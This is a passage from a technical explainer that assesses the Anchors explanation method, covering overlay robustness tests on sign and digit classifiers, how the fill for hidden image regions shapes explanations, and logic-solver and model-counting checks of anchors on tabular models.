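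"Anchors: High-Precision Model-Agnostic Explanations" uses the figure to argue that legs and dry land are less essential to the network than a person would expect. The selection of images doesn't undermine this conclusion, because a single confident "beagle" underwater is enough to show that the network can do without dry land. But the row of beagles doesn't show that the prediction holds on nearly any background.

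Alibi, the later software, makes this mistake easier to avoid. According to Seldon's documentation, it returns both examples where the anchor held and examples where it failed.

### A "keep right" sign that became "yield"

Wu and colleagues used a network trained on ten classes from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. They took the anchor for a "keep right" sign, a white arrow on a blue disc, and put it on a new background. The network classified the result as "yield", a white triangle with a red border, with 99.92% confidence.

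This one picture shows that the anchor is not strictly sufficient, but it does not contradict the claimed 95% precision. Both this picture and the beagle examples were chosen, so neither can be used to estimate the failure rate.

The confidence shows that the network did not rate two signs as about equally likely. But precision doesn't take confidence into account, so a change to "yield" at 51% would have counted as the same failure. Neural networks are also often very confident about pictures unlike anything in their training data, and a sign with its background replaced may be such a picture.

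### A hundred digits and a hundred signs

In the larger and more informative test, Wu and colleagues took 100 anchors for traffic signs and 100 for handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small black-and-white images. They overlaid each anchor on 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 other images, and counted it as robust only if the network gave the original prediction every time. The table shows the share of anchors that passed.

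| Anchors for | 10 images | 100 images | 500 images | 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 85% | 52% | 40% | 37% |
| Traffic signs | 72% | 23% | 16% | 15% |

The sign anchors fixed an average of 558 of 1,024 pixels (54%), nearly as large a share of the image as the digit anchors fixed. The overlay therefore typically changed less than half of the image, yet 85 of the 100 sign anchors failed at least once. Wu and colleagues report a score of 100% for VeriX's own explanations, which depends on the kinds of change those explanations are meant to withstand.

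The two networks were small, with accuracies of 92.26% and 93.83%. Good digit classifiers have exceeded 99% for decades, and a stronger network's predictions might have stayed the same on more of the composites. The results are therefore not an estimate of how often anchors fail in general.

### What a 95% promise allows

Suppose that an anchor has precision p on images like those in the test. The chance that it gets through n independent draws without a failure is

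$$\Pr(\text{no failure in } n \text{ draws})=p^{\,n}$$

With p = 0.95, this probability is 0.60 for ten draws, 0.006 for a hundred, and about 5 in 10^23, effectively zero, for a thousand. If every anchor in the test had a precision of exactly 0.95, about 60 of every 100 anchors would have passed on ten images, and probably none or one would have passed on a hundred images.

Both sets of anchors did better than that at every stage, so even a score of 15% is consistent with the promised precision. To have even a 50% chance of passing on 1,000 images, an anchor would need a precision of about 99.93%, far above the method's target.

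The test does show how limited an anchor's guarantee is. Someone who took "these patches are enough" literally would have been wrong about at least 85 of the 100 signs, and Wu and colleagues needed only 1,000 pictures to find the exceptions. An attacker or a busy road can supply many more. Because precision is an average, the exceptions could also all involve a single class of sign, which would matter to a driver.

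### Some anchors are much better than others

The shape of the results is more interesting than the final scores. If anchor i has precision p_i, the expected share of N anchors that pass on n images is the average

$$S(n)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,n}$$

If all the digit anchors had the same precision, a pass rate of 85% on ten images would imply a precision of about 0.984. The pass rate on a hundred images would then be 0.85^10, or about 20%, but it was 52% in the test. For signs, the same calculation gives about 4%, but the actual rate was 23%.

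With only 100 anchors, the 85% pass rate on ten images is uncertain by about seven percentage points. Chance could therefore explain part of the gap at 100 images, but the gap at 500 is too large for that. Even if the true pass rate on ten images were 91%, only about 1% of the digit anchors would survive 500 images if all were equally precise, but 40% did in the test. The anchors must therefore differ widely in precision, with some failing quickly and others hardly ever.

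The pass rates do not show exactly how widely. The table compares the measured rates for digits with the rates that three assumed sets of anchors would produce.

| Precision of the digit anchors | 10 | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured pass rates | 85% | 52% | 40% | 37% |
| All at 0.984 | 85% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 28% at 0.95, 19% at 0.98, 17% at 0.997, 36% at 1 | 85% | 51% | 40% | 37% |
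| 5% at 0.5, 42% at 0.975, 17% at 0.997, 36% at 1 | 85% | 52% | 40% | 37% |

Every anchor in the third row meets the 95% threshold, while one anchor in twenty in the last row fails on half of all images. The test cannot distinguish these cases because their pass rates are practically the same. Even the last case might be allowed, since δ = 0.05 permits a bad estimate in about one run in twenty.

The sign results are ambiguous in the same way. The measured pass rates were 72%, 23%, 16% and 15%. If 52% of the anchors had a precision of 0.95, 28% had 0.98, 5% had 0.997 and 15% never failed, the pass rates would be 74%, 23%, 16% and 15%.

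The figures for ten images limit how many anchors can have low precision. An anchor with a precision of 0.7 or less has at most a 3% chance of passing on ten images, so nearly all such anchors must be among those that failed at this stage. There can be at most about 15 of them among the digits and 29 among the signs, allowing for some chance variation. Most of the anchors therefore held on most of the new backgrounds, a rather better result for Anchors than the all-or-nothing scores suggest.

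The digit anchors that passed on all 1,000 images are probably very reliable, at least on this test, because an anchor that failed on 0.3% of images would have only a 5% chance of passing on all 1,000.

Users would have trouble telling good anchors from mediocre ones. Suppose the search draws 100 copies and the prediction stays the same on all of them. An anchor that never fails would always produce this result, but one with a precision of 0.97 would also produce it about 5% of the time, even though it would fail on about 30 of the next 1,000 backgrounds.

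### Does the composite still show the same thing?

A defender of Anchors can object that pasting one digit over another may produce a third. For example, if the anchor for a "3" leaves the left side of the picture free, strokes from another image could close the two curves and make an "8". A network that then predicts "8" has classified the picture correctly.

The same doubt applies to the "keep right" example, because Wu and colleagues do not describe the new background in their text. If it came from a photograph of a yield sign and the anchor left part of that sign's red border visible, the composite would contain pieces of two signs, and "yield" would be a defensible answer. If the background were a plain road or a hedge, the error would be much more serious. Their pass rates also do not separate composites that had become a different digit or sign from those that the network got wrong.

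This objection is a better defense of the network than of the anchor. An anchor is supposed to keep the model's prediction the same when the rest of the image changes, whether or not that prediction is correct. If new strokes can turn the "3" into an "8", the prediction of "3" depended on the empty left side, as the prediction of "2" did on the black background, and an anchor that left out the empty side was not sufficient.

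It is fair to ask which exceptions to an anchor matter. Nobody who reads an anchor for a road sign expects it to hold after someone has glued half of another sign on top. Researchers could answer much of this objection by asking people to label the composites and excluding those in which they no longer recognised the original object. But defenders of Anchors can't easily reject the overlays as unnatural while accepting the beagle with a human body, because Ribeiro and colleagues made their own composites in much the same way.

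Strange composites can also affect which anchor the search finds. *GANchors* (2019) compares digit anchors found by stitching in parts of random images with those found when a generative network fills the gaps with more realistic strokes. It warns that stitching may produce explanations that reflect outlying signals in the random images. A segment could then enter an anchor because it counteracts an odd stroke from another digit, even though it might be unnecessary on any normal picture.

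Networks also fail on unmodified photographs. *Noise or Signal* (2020) describes cases in which a network recognises the object when it appears alone but gives the full photograph the wrong class, the same one it predicts from the background. These cases made up about 3% of the predictions of a network trained on ordinary photographs.

Even an anchor that covered the whole object would often fall short of 95% precision on some backgrounds. *ImageNet-E* (2023) changed only the backgrounds of photographs and found that accuracy fell by as much as 13.34 percentage points, and by up to 35.52 points with heavily textured backgrounds such as leopard fur. One network classified a goldfish as a dishwasher when the background was an "eight diagrams" pattern, perhaps because the pattern resembled dishes.

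A fall of 13.34 points means that the prediction changed on at least 13.34% of the photographs, so "the whole object" would have had an average precision of at most about 0.87 as an anchor under those conditions, and at most about 0.64 with the worst textures. If the Anchors search used such backgrounds, it would have to add parts of the original background to many anchors to reach the required precision. The resulting explanations would look worse but describe the network more accurately.

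### A search with one fill and a test with another

The second objection is that Wu and colleagues do not state which fill, segmentation algorithm or value of τ they used to find the anchors. This matters because the 95% applies only to images drawn from the D on which the search measured precision.

According to Seldon's documentation, Alibi fills a hidden segment with the segment's average value unless the user supplies background images. Since this leaves the black parts of a digit image black, the search would not need to include the left side of the "3" in the anchor. The overlay test would then add strokes there and record a failure, even though Anchors gives no guarantee for images of that kind.

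Giving Alibi background images would bring its search closer to the test, but it would still leave about half of the segments outside the anchor in place, while the overlays replace them all. If Wu and colleagues instead searched with the full covering that Ribeiro and colleagues describe, using similar images, their test is a fair check of the 95%.

A mismatch between the search and the test would make it unfair to say that Anchors had failed to achieve its stated precision. But someone who had used the default settings would still have an anchor with a precision of 0.95 and no information about how it behaves with a different road in the background. Choosing a more realistic fill is a separate problem that affects both the search and the test.

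The overlay test may also have been too easy for some anchors. MNIST digits sit in a box of about 20 by 20 pixels in the middle of a 28-by-28 image, so most of the 384 pixels around the edge are black in every picture. The average digit anchor left 289 pixels free. If nearly all of an anchor's free pixels lay near the edge, the overlay mostly replaced black with black, and the anchor passed because the image barely changed. This could explain some of the 37% that passed on all 1,000 images.

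The other images could help in a different way if they came from the same collection. About one in ten would then show the same digit as the anchor, and the strokes pasted from those images would support the original prediction.

### Counting failures

Reporting the share of failures for each anchor would avoid much of this guesswork. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) does roughly this for a detector that finds seals in photographs. The researchers pasted each of 44 seals into 15 new environments, making 660 composites. The detector missed the seal in 42 of them, or 6.4%.

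The detector lost 31.8% of the seals on beaches, 18.2% on rocky ground and 15.9% in winter scenes, but almost none in offices, cities or deserts. Sand, rocks or snow sometimes covered features of the animal, so a few of these failures may have been due more to a hidden seal than to a confusing background. Average confidence fell by only 0.031, with a standard deviation of 0.188, so it probably changed little for most composites and fell sharply for a few.

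The same detector would look much worse under an all-or-nothing score, which counts a seal only if the detector passes in all 15 environments. It failed on 14 of the 44 seals in the beach environment alone, so at most 30 seals, or 68%, could have counted. If the 42 failures had fallen on 42 different seals, the score would have been under 5%, even though the failure rate would still be 6.4%.

In the seal test, the detector also often labelled parts of the background as seals in cloud and studio scenes. An explainer that checks only whether the prediction is still "seal" could count such a picture as a success even though the pasted animal had contributed nothing.

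These were whole seals rather than anchors, and the detector was a different kind of model from the sign classifier. Still, someone would need a similar breakdown by environment before relying on an anchor. Knowing that an anchor holds in cities but often fails on beaches is far more useful than knowing that it is "94% precise" or "not robust".

The backgrounds that lower a classifier's accuracy also seem partly predictable. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) reports that, across 18 classifiers, accuracy on the hardest pairing of foreground and background labels was on average 6.7 percentage points below the mean over 64 pairings. The gap was almost the same on a third set of 1,600 photographs, none of which appeared in the earlier sets.

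A loss of six or seven points is modest compared with the overlay results, but the two figures measure different kinds of worst case. Accuracy on the hardest pairing is an average over many photographs, whereas an anchor fails the overlay test if just one picture in a thousand is bad. Because the results are consistent across classifiers and images, a tester could collect backgrounds that defeat one model and try them on the anchors of another. Even a crude search might find such backgrounds, because the full search for the hardest pairing had no clear advantage over trying random pairings and keeping the worst.

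## What should fill the hidden parts of the image?

Whether an anchor holds depends on what replaces the rest of the picture, both in the search that finds the anchor and in any later test. No replacement is neutral, because a patch of pixels cannot be deleted from an image the way a word can be deleted from a text. As Jain, Salman and colleagues explain in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022), a convolutional network slides small filters across a complete grid of pixels, so it cannot ignore a missing region. Even black is not neutral, because it is also the colour of tyres and night skies.

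Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, give a test of whether a fill really removes anything:

$$F(x,S)=F(x',S)\quad\text{whenever}\quad x_S=x'_S$$

If two images match in the set S of visible parts, the model's output F after the fill must be the same for both. Black and grey fills meet this requirement. Blur fails because the blurred patch still depends on the hidden pixels, and a large shape such as a mountain remains visible. Filling each segment with its own average colour, the default in LIME and Alibi, also depends on the hidden pixels, though it reveals less about them.

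The fill can even reverse the sign of a LIME weight. For a model that adds up weighted pixel values, the formula from Garreau and Mardaoui multiplies each coefficient by the difference between the pixel and its replacement. A uniform segment with brightness 0.9 and coefficients that add up to 1 has a weight of 0.9 with a black fill, 0.4 with mid-grey, 0 with its own average colour and −0.1 with white.

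### One anchor, four fills

Suppose a classifier labels a picture "wolf" if at least a third of it is white, and "husky" otherwise. This is a cruder version of the snow detector from the LIME paper. The photograph shows a wolf in snow, the candidate anchor is the wolf's face, and the explainer covers everything else. Suppose also that one in ten other photographs is white enough to be labeled "wolf", and that a generative model paints snow around a wolf's face 97% of the time.

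| Fill | Question the anchor then answers | Precision of "the face" | Passes at 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey or black | Is the face enough on a blank background? | 0% | No |
| Each segment's average colour | Is it enough if the rest loses its detail but keeps its colours? | 100% | Yes |
| Another photograph | Is it enough in an unrelated scene? | 10% | No |
| Generated content | Is it enough in the scenes the generator usually paints around it? | 97% | Yes |

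The classifier ignores the face completely, yet the face passes the precision test under the two fills that change the picture least. With average colours the snow stays white, so even the empty rule has a precision of 100% and Anchors would return no patches, which at least looks odd. The generated fill is more misleading because, if the generator paints less snow when no wolf is visible, the empty rule fails and the search can return the face as a normal-looking anchor.

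Covert and colleagues nevertheless make a serious argument for realistic fills. They argue that only one way of removing features is consistent with the standard axioms of probability, which is to average the model's output over the values the hidden features tend to have, given the visible ones:

$$F(x_S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

A perfect generator would draw its fills from this distribution. Pasting in unrelated photographs is closer to kernel SHAP's default. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that this default matches this average only if the features are independent. Wolves and snow are not independent, so the two methods can give different results. The realistic average shows what a visible face implies about the prediction on real photographs. Testing whether the network responds to the face itself requires backgrounds that break the link with snow.

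### What networks do with blank patches

Models can behave differently on artificial inputs, so explanations drawn from such inputs may not reflect normal use.

When Jain and colleagues blacked out random squares in ImageNet photographs, the predictions of ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the image was black, the new labels were mostly unrelated to the picture. They also ran LIME on 10,000 images with eight different fill colours. For any two colours, the top-ranked patches agreed little more than random choices would. Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, since LIME scored 196 patches from 1,000 copies, but a user who changed only the colour would still have received a different explanation.

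*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan on which a classifier's prediction changed from "tumour" to "healthy" after black patches covered irrelevant areas, although the tumour was still visible. Across many scans, the errors tended towards "healthy". If Anchors filled hidden areas with black, it might need a very large anchor for a scan with a tumour, while almost any patch of a healthy scan could qualify as an anchor. Neither result would reveal much about how the classifier processes a complete scan.

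### LIME-G: painting in a plausible replacement

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, tried to avoid such pictures with an inpainter, a neural network that fills gaps in photographs. Their method, LIME-G, works like LIME but uses the inpainter DeepFill to fill the hidden segments instead of leaving them grey.

The first test measured how well different fills remove an object. The Inception network correctly classified 92.3% of 1,000 bird photographs. Its accuracy fell to 26.4% when the bird was blurred, 13.3% with a grey fill, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with random noise. Inpainting therefore removed the birds better than blur or grey, but accuracy was lowest with noise, even though noise looks nothing like a photograph. Some of the 8.9% accuracy left after inpainting may come from backgrounds that hint at the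 species.

About a fifth of LIME's grey copies were labelled "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). The probability of the original class was often near zero whichever segments the grey covered, so LIME had little to learn from. LIME-G's explanations were more stable across five sets of 500 copies. With 50 segments, their rank correlation was 0.667, compared with 0.573 for LIME. With 150 segments, it was 0.379, compared with 0.155.

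LIME-G was only slightly more accurate than LIME. The error in locating the main object fell from 28.1% to 26.6%, and the deletion score, where lower is better, fell from 0.136 to 0.117. On a third test, which crops the picture to the highest-scoring region, the two methods performed about the same.

Inpainting would be harder with Anchors, because it keeps a piece of the object and hides most of the scene. When Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill to paint new backgrounds around 50 birds, it added feathers and beaks to the scenery. An anchor for "bird" could pass the precision test on such copies just because the inpainter had added more bird parts.

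Newer generators have related problems. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses Stable Diffusion to repaint parts of an image so that they show the classifier's second-choice class. It repaints at most half of the image, because beyond that the generator often just adds another object. It also excludes classes that Stable Diffusion cannot draw reliably, many of which are fine-grained.

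### *Inpainting Insights*: better pictures, slightly better explanations

*Inpainting Insights*, from July 2026, begins with a photograph of a band-aid. LIME never ranked the band-aid as the most important segment with any of eight simple fills, including black and several kinds of average colour. The paper's own method, LILI, which replaces DeepFill with a newer inpainter called LaMa, did rank it first.

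Unlike a grey patch, LaMa could restore the object it was supposed to remove. In one picture, the hidden segments left thin edges of three rose hips visible, and LaMa used those edges to paint the rose hips back. LILI therefore widens the hidden area by a few pixels. In the researchers' examples, widening it by eight pixels removed the object, and the network's confidence dropped sharply.

They measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a network's internal activations on real and altered images. A lower distance means a closer match. LILI scored 6.7, plain LIME 30.5 and LIME-G 56.5, so by this measure the older inpainter's images were less realistic than images with flat patches. But a low distance doesn't prove that a fill is good, because an inpainter that restored every hidden object would also score well.

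To test fidelity, the researchers cropped each image to the smallest rectangle around the highest-scoring segments, enlarged the crop and ran the network on it. The score is

$$s=\ln\bigl(\max(a,\,0.05)\bigr)-\ln p$$

where a is the crop's share of the image and p is the probability of the original class. A lower score is better, since it means that a small crop is enough for a confident prediction. The table gives the average over 100 images for each amount of widening. The last column gives the agreement between ten runs on each image about the ranking of the top ten segments. For the two inpainting methods, the stability test used five pixels of widening.

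| Method | Fidelity, 0 px | 3 px | 5 px | 8 px | Agreement between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | −1.625 | – | – | – | 0.889 |
| LIME-G | −1.637 | −1.699 | −1.647 | −1.744 | 0.723 |
| LILI | −1.766 | −1.816 | −1.733 | −1.692 | 0.852 |

LILI beat LIME at every width. Its best score is 0.19 lower than LIME's, which corresponds to a crop about 17% smaller at the same probability. This gain is modest compared with the variation between images, since the middle half of LILI's scores at that width spans 1.07. The researchers also tried all four widths on the same 100 images, so the best result may be partly due to chance. The crop test is also biased towards explanations whose top segments lie close together. LILI took about 12 seconds per image, compared with four for LIME.

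### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

LIME had the highest agreement between runs and the worst fidelity score. *Inpainting Insights* suggests that its runs agree more because LIME always gives a hidden segment the same colour. An inpainter's fill depends on which other segments are hidden, so the same segment can look different from one copy of the image to another. Widening the hidden areas also makes neighbouring segments overlap.

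Agreement between runs measures only how noisy LIME's explanations are, so explanations that agree can still be wrong. If the band-aid is nearly the same colour as its replacement, hiding it barely changes the picture, and LIME will give it a low weight in every run, even if the model relies on it.

LIME-G was also more stable than LIME in the 2019 study but less stable in the 2026 one. The earlier study compared it with LIME using a grey fill, and the later one with LIME using each segment's average colour, which probably disrupts the network less. The studies also used different networks and measures of agreement, so neither result settles whether inpainting generally makes explanations more stable.

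### What a generator adds to the explanation

Unrealistic fills, such as a beagle under water or an anchor pasted over another road sign, can reveal odd behaviour that will never occur in practice. Realistic fills keep the inputs closer to the images the network was trained on, but the explanation then depends on the generator as well as the network. The measured precision does not cover backgrounds that the generator never produces.

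*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* cites medical work that replaces lesions with realistic healthy tissue. If the generator learned from one hospital's scans, the explanation depends on what healthy tissue looks like in those scans. Researchers who limit a logic solver's checks to plausible inputs face a similar problem, because someone has to define "plausible".

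Some simpler compromises need no generator. *IBO* (2024), which deals with microscope images of tissue, describes filling a gap with pixel values drawn from the image's own range of intensities, or with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels. The first method can still leave visible artifacts.

### Doing without a fill

Some networks can process an incomplete image. A vision transformer turns an image into small patches called tokens, and Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for the hidden areas. The transformer usually kept its prediction or gave a related one. Retraining it on incomplete images hardly changed its behaviour, which suggests that missing tokens did not disrupt it much. In a test that removed the top-ranked patches, LIME's explanations did better than random ones for the transformer but not for ResNet-50.

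This solution requires access to the network's internals, so it can't be used on a black box. Because it uses no fill, its explanations don't vary with fill colour, but that consistency is not evidence that they are accurate.

Sridhar and colleagues keep the black patches and correct the model's output instead. Their method, MCal, fits a linear formula that maps the class scores for a masked image to the prediction for the complete one. It takes little computation, and it often reduced the drift towards particular classes more than retraining did. But the explanation then describes the corrected model, and an anchor with 95% precision for that model may have much lower precision for the uncorrected model in use. The fitting also pushes the corrected prediction towards "tumour" when the mask covers the tumour, even though the prediction should then change.

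### Anchors from different photographs

The choice of fill is also why Ribeiro and colleagues admit that their image perturbations cannot support comparisons across images. They say that finding a better perturbation distribution, which reveals the model's behaviour while changing parts that people can understand, is an open challenge for all methods of this kind.

Suppose the anchor for a beagle has two patches and the anchor for a cat has six. The network may need more of the cat to recognise it, or the photographs pasted around the cat may contain more patterns that suggest other labels. The sizes of the two anchors therefore don't show which animal the network recognises more easily, even if both anchors have a precision of 95%. Testing one anchor on the same photograph with several fills is more informative. If the anchor holds with grey, unrelated scenes and painted backgrounds, it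 is less likely to be a product of any one fill.

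## How often are anchors wrong when every possible input is checked?

Testing an anchor with several fills can expose a weakness but cannot rule out others. For tables whose columns each have a limited number of values, a logic solver can search every possible input for one that satisfies the anchor but gets a different prediction. When researchers ran this check on models of income, credit and reoffending, the solver found such an input for more than 80% of the anchors on four of five datasets and for 3% on the fifth.

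Checking every possible input is a stricter test than the 95% precision that anchors are designed to meet, and many of the inputs on which they fail could never occur. Later work that excluded unrealistic inputs found far fewer failures.

### Rules without exceptions

A set of features A is strictly sufficient for the prediction on an input v if every input with the same values for those features gets the same prediction:

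$$\forall x:\;\Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in A}x_i=v_i\Bigr]\rightarrow f(x)=f(v)$$

The symbol ∀ means "for every", and ∧ joins the conditions with "and". The formula contains no perturbation distribution D, no threshold τ and no allowance δ for sampling error.

An abductive explanation is a strictly sufficient set of features that would no longer be sufficient if any one of them were removed. The name comes from abduction, which means reasoning from an observation back to facts that would explain it.

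Suppose a model takes six features, x1 to x6, each either 0 or 1. It predicts 1 when x1 = 1 and at least one other feature is 0. Otherwise it predicts 0. For the input (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), it predicts 1. The rule "x1 = 1" leaves 32 combinations of the other five features, and the model predicts 1 for 31 of them. If all 32 are equally likely under D, the rule has a precision of 31/32, or 0.969. It is a valid anchor at τ = 0.95, but it is not strictly sufficient, because the model predicts 0 when all six features are 1.

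Adding any of the zeros fixes this. The pair {x1 = 1, x2 = 0} rules out the exception, and neither value is enough alone, so the pair is an abductive explanation. The same is true of x1 paired with x3, x4, x5 or x6, so this prediction has five abductive explanations.

Precision can fall when a rule gets longer. For the input (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), the rule "x1 = 1" still has a precision of 0.969, but "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1" has a precision of only 15/16, or 0.9375, so the longer rule fails the test that the shorter one passes. This cannot happen with strict sufficiency, because adding conditions to a rule with no exceptions never creates one.

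This makes abductive explanations fairly simple to construct. In *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) developed a method for any model that can be expressed as logical constraints. The basic procedure starts with all the features and goes through them one at a time, removing a feature only if a solver proves that the rest are still sufficient.

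### How a solver tests an anchor

Running the model on every input quickly becomes impractical. Twelve columns with five values each already allow 244 million records. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, describes the alternative, which is to ask a solver whether a counterexample exists:

$$\exists x:\;\Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in A}x_i=v_i\Bigr]\wedge f(x)\ne f(v)$$

The symbol ∃ means "there is". If the solver finds such an x, the anchor is not strictly sufficient. If it proves there is none, the anchor holds for every input. The solver can rule out large groups of inputs at once, but it needs the model's inner workings written as a set of formulas, even if the anchor came from a black-box method.

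In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) applied this test to boosted trees. These models have a group of small decision trees for each class. Each tree checks a few conditions on the input and gives a score, and the class with the highest total wins. The researchers turned every path through a tree into a statement of the form "if the input meets these conditions, the score is this". They added up the scores for each class and used the solver Z3 to search for an input that satisfied the anchor while another class won.

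They illustrate the test with a tiny model that sorts animals into seven classes, using one tree per class, each of which tests a single feature. The model classified a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchors explained this with four conditions: no hair, no milk, teeth and no fins. (The paper prints "not toothed" in one place and "toothed" in another; the second fits a snake with fangs.) A toad meets the same four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The amphibian tree tests only for a tail and gives the tailless toad a score of 0.0079, while the reptile tree tests only for venom and gives it −0.0445.

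The toad is in the dataset, so this counterexample is realistic. Others are less realistic, such as an animal with both teeth and feathers. It could also satisfy the anchor, and the model would classify it as a bird, but no living animal has both features.

The solver can also repair an anchor. It starts from the full description of the input and first tries to drop features outside the anchor, to keep as much of the anchor as possible. For the pit viper, the repaired anchor has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. Only two of them come from the original anchor.

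### Most anchors failed on four of five datasets

The main experiment used five datasets. Adult contains census records for predicting income, lending covers loans, recidivism ("rcdv" in Marques-Silva) and compas cover reoffending, and german covers credit risk. Ignatiev and colleagues trained a model with 50 trees per class on each dataset, ran Anchors on every distinct record and passed each anchor to the solver.

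In the table, "incorrect" means the solver found a counterexample. "Redundant" means the anchor was strictly sufficient but contained a feature it did not need, and "correct" means it was an abductive explanation. The last two columns give the average number of features in the anchors and in the solver's corrected versions.

| Dataset | Distinct records | Incorrect | Redundant | Correct | Anchor length | Corrected length |
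|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Rule lengths help explain why lending is so different. A strictly sufficient rule for that model needs only 1.4 features on average, so a short anchor has a good chance of being strictly sufficient. On german, the corrected rules have nine features, compared with about two for the anchors. Ranking the datasets by the share of incorrect anchors gives the same order as ranking them by the gap in length between anchors and corrected rules. This is partly inevitable, since correcting an anchor usually means adding features, but it suggests that Anchors fails this test mainly because its rules are too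 short.

LIME did no better overall. Its explanations were incorrect for 61.3% of the records on adult, 24.0% on lending, 94.1% on recidivism, 71.9% on compas and 85.3% on german. Four of these figures are lower than those for Anchors, but the comparison favored LIME. LIME doesn't determine how many features to report, so the researchers set the number to match an abductive explanation for the same record, while Anchors had to determine the number itself.

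Marques-Silva cites the results for Anchors as evidence against the "myth" that model-agnostic methods find sufficient reasons for a prediction. The results do refute that claim if "sufficient" is meant strictly, but they do not measure how serious the failures are, because the solver answers only yes or no. In the six-feature example, "x1 = 1" counts as incorrect because of one exception in 32. It would also count as incorrect if the exception were one in a million, or if half of all inputs were exceptions.

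### Counting the exceptions

*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting* (Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues, also 2019) estimated how many exceptions anchors have. Model counting means counting the solutions, or "models", of a logical formula. The method counts the inputs that satisfy an anchor, then counts how many of those also get the original prediction. Dividing the second count by the first gives the anchor's precision when every possible input is equally likely.

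They used binarized neural networks, in which every weight and signal between layers is either −1 or 1, because logical formulas can represent such networks exactly. The network for the adult dataset had about 25 neurons per layer, yet its formula had 50,000 variables and 202,000 clauses. Exact counting was impractical at that size, so they estimated the counts with a program called ApproxMC3.

The researchers checked 300 anchors on each of three datasets. Anchors had reported an average precision of about 0.99 on all three. The table shows how much lower the counted precision was, first over all inputs and then over nearby inputs, where at most half of the features outside the anchor differ from the original record.

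| Dataset | Average shortfall, all inputs | Average shortfall, nearby inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Recidivism | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Lending | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The average precision over all inputs was thus roughly 0.65 on adult, 0.74 on recidivism and 0.86 on lending. On adult, the rules failed on average for about a third of the inputs they covered. Counting only nearby inputs raised the average, as expected for a method that aims to be accurate close to the original input, but it stayed below 0.95 on every dataset.

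With the settings used here, ApproxMC3 formally guarantees only that each count has at least an 80% chance of being within a factor of 1.8 of the truth. A ratio of two such counts could be off by a factor of more than three, so the guarantee alone would not establish a shortfall of 0.34. Narodytska and colleagues rely on earlier tests in which the typical error was about 4%, and they report similar accuracy in their own trials. They note that ordinary random sampling would have been enough for the count over all inputs. The solver is more useful when the inputs must meet extra conditions.

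### How the same method can score 99% and fail

On real records from the adult, lending and recidivism datasets, simulated users who relied on anchors were right in 93.4% to 99.7% of the cases the rules covered. These figures measure something different from the failure rates of 80.5% and 99.4%, so both can be correct even though they seem to conflict.

Rare exceptions can account for part of the gap. An anchor on the adult dataset typically fixes about three of the 12 columns. If the other nine had five possible values each, nearly two million different records would satisfy the anchor. If it held for all but one of them, its precision would be 0.9999995, but the solver would still classify it as incorrect. If every anchor on a dataset were like this, all of them would be incorrect despite an almost perfect average precision.

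Rare exceptions cannot be the whole explanation, because exceptions appear to be common in the model counts. The inputs also differ. The simulated users made predictions about real people and loans, which cover a tiny part of the space of possible records. The solver and the counter also cover records such as husbands who have never married and 20-year-old widows with three degrees. A model is trained on combinations that occur in its data, so its output on bizarre ones can be almost arbitrary. An anchor can therefore be highly reliable on real records and poor on bizarre ones.

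Part of the gap may come from the studies' use of different models. The solver checks used smaller sets of boosted trees than the tests with simulated users, and the counts used binarized networks. Nobody seems to have run all three tests on the same models and anchors.

### Did Anchors promise strict sufficiency?

The formal definition of an anchor allows exceptions, so many of the anchors that the 2019 solver check labelled "incorrect" are valid under that definition.

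The wording of the Anchors paper does, however, give the critics some support. Marques-Silva quotes the sentence that introduces the idea, which states that an anchor fixes the prediction locally, so that "changes to the rest of the feature values of the instance do not matter". Read literally, this is close to strict sufficiency, as is the title of Ribeiro and colleagues' 2016 workshop paper, *Nothing Else Matters*. The word "locally" softens the claim without setting a clear limit. A user who had read only that sentence would be surprised by the solver's results, although the formula allows for them.

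The second line of defence is that many of the solver's counterexamples are impossible. Marques-Silva acknowledges this criticism, and Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, tested how much it matters. They gave the solver background knowledge in the form of rules such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". If φ(x) means that the input x obeys all the rules, the search for a counterexample becomes

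$$\exists x:\;\Bigl[\bigwedge_{i\in A}x_i=v_i\Bigr]\wedge\varphi(x)\wedge f(x)\ne f(v)$$

In the six-feature example, a rule that x2 and x3 are never both 1 would make the only exception impossible, so "x1 = 1" would become strictly sufficient. In the animal example, a rule that toothed animals have no feathers would remove the toothed bird but leave the toad.

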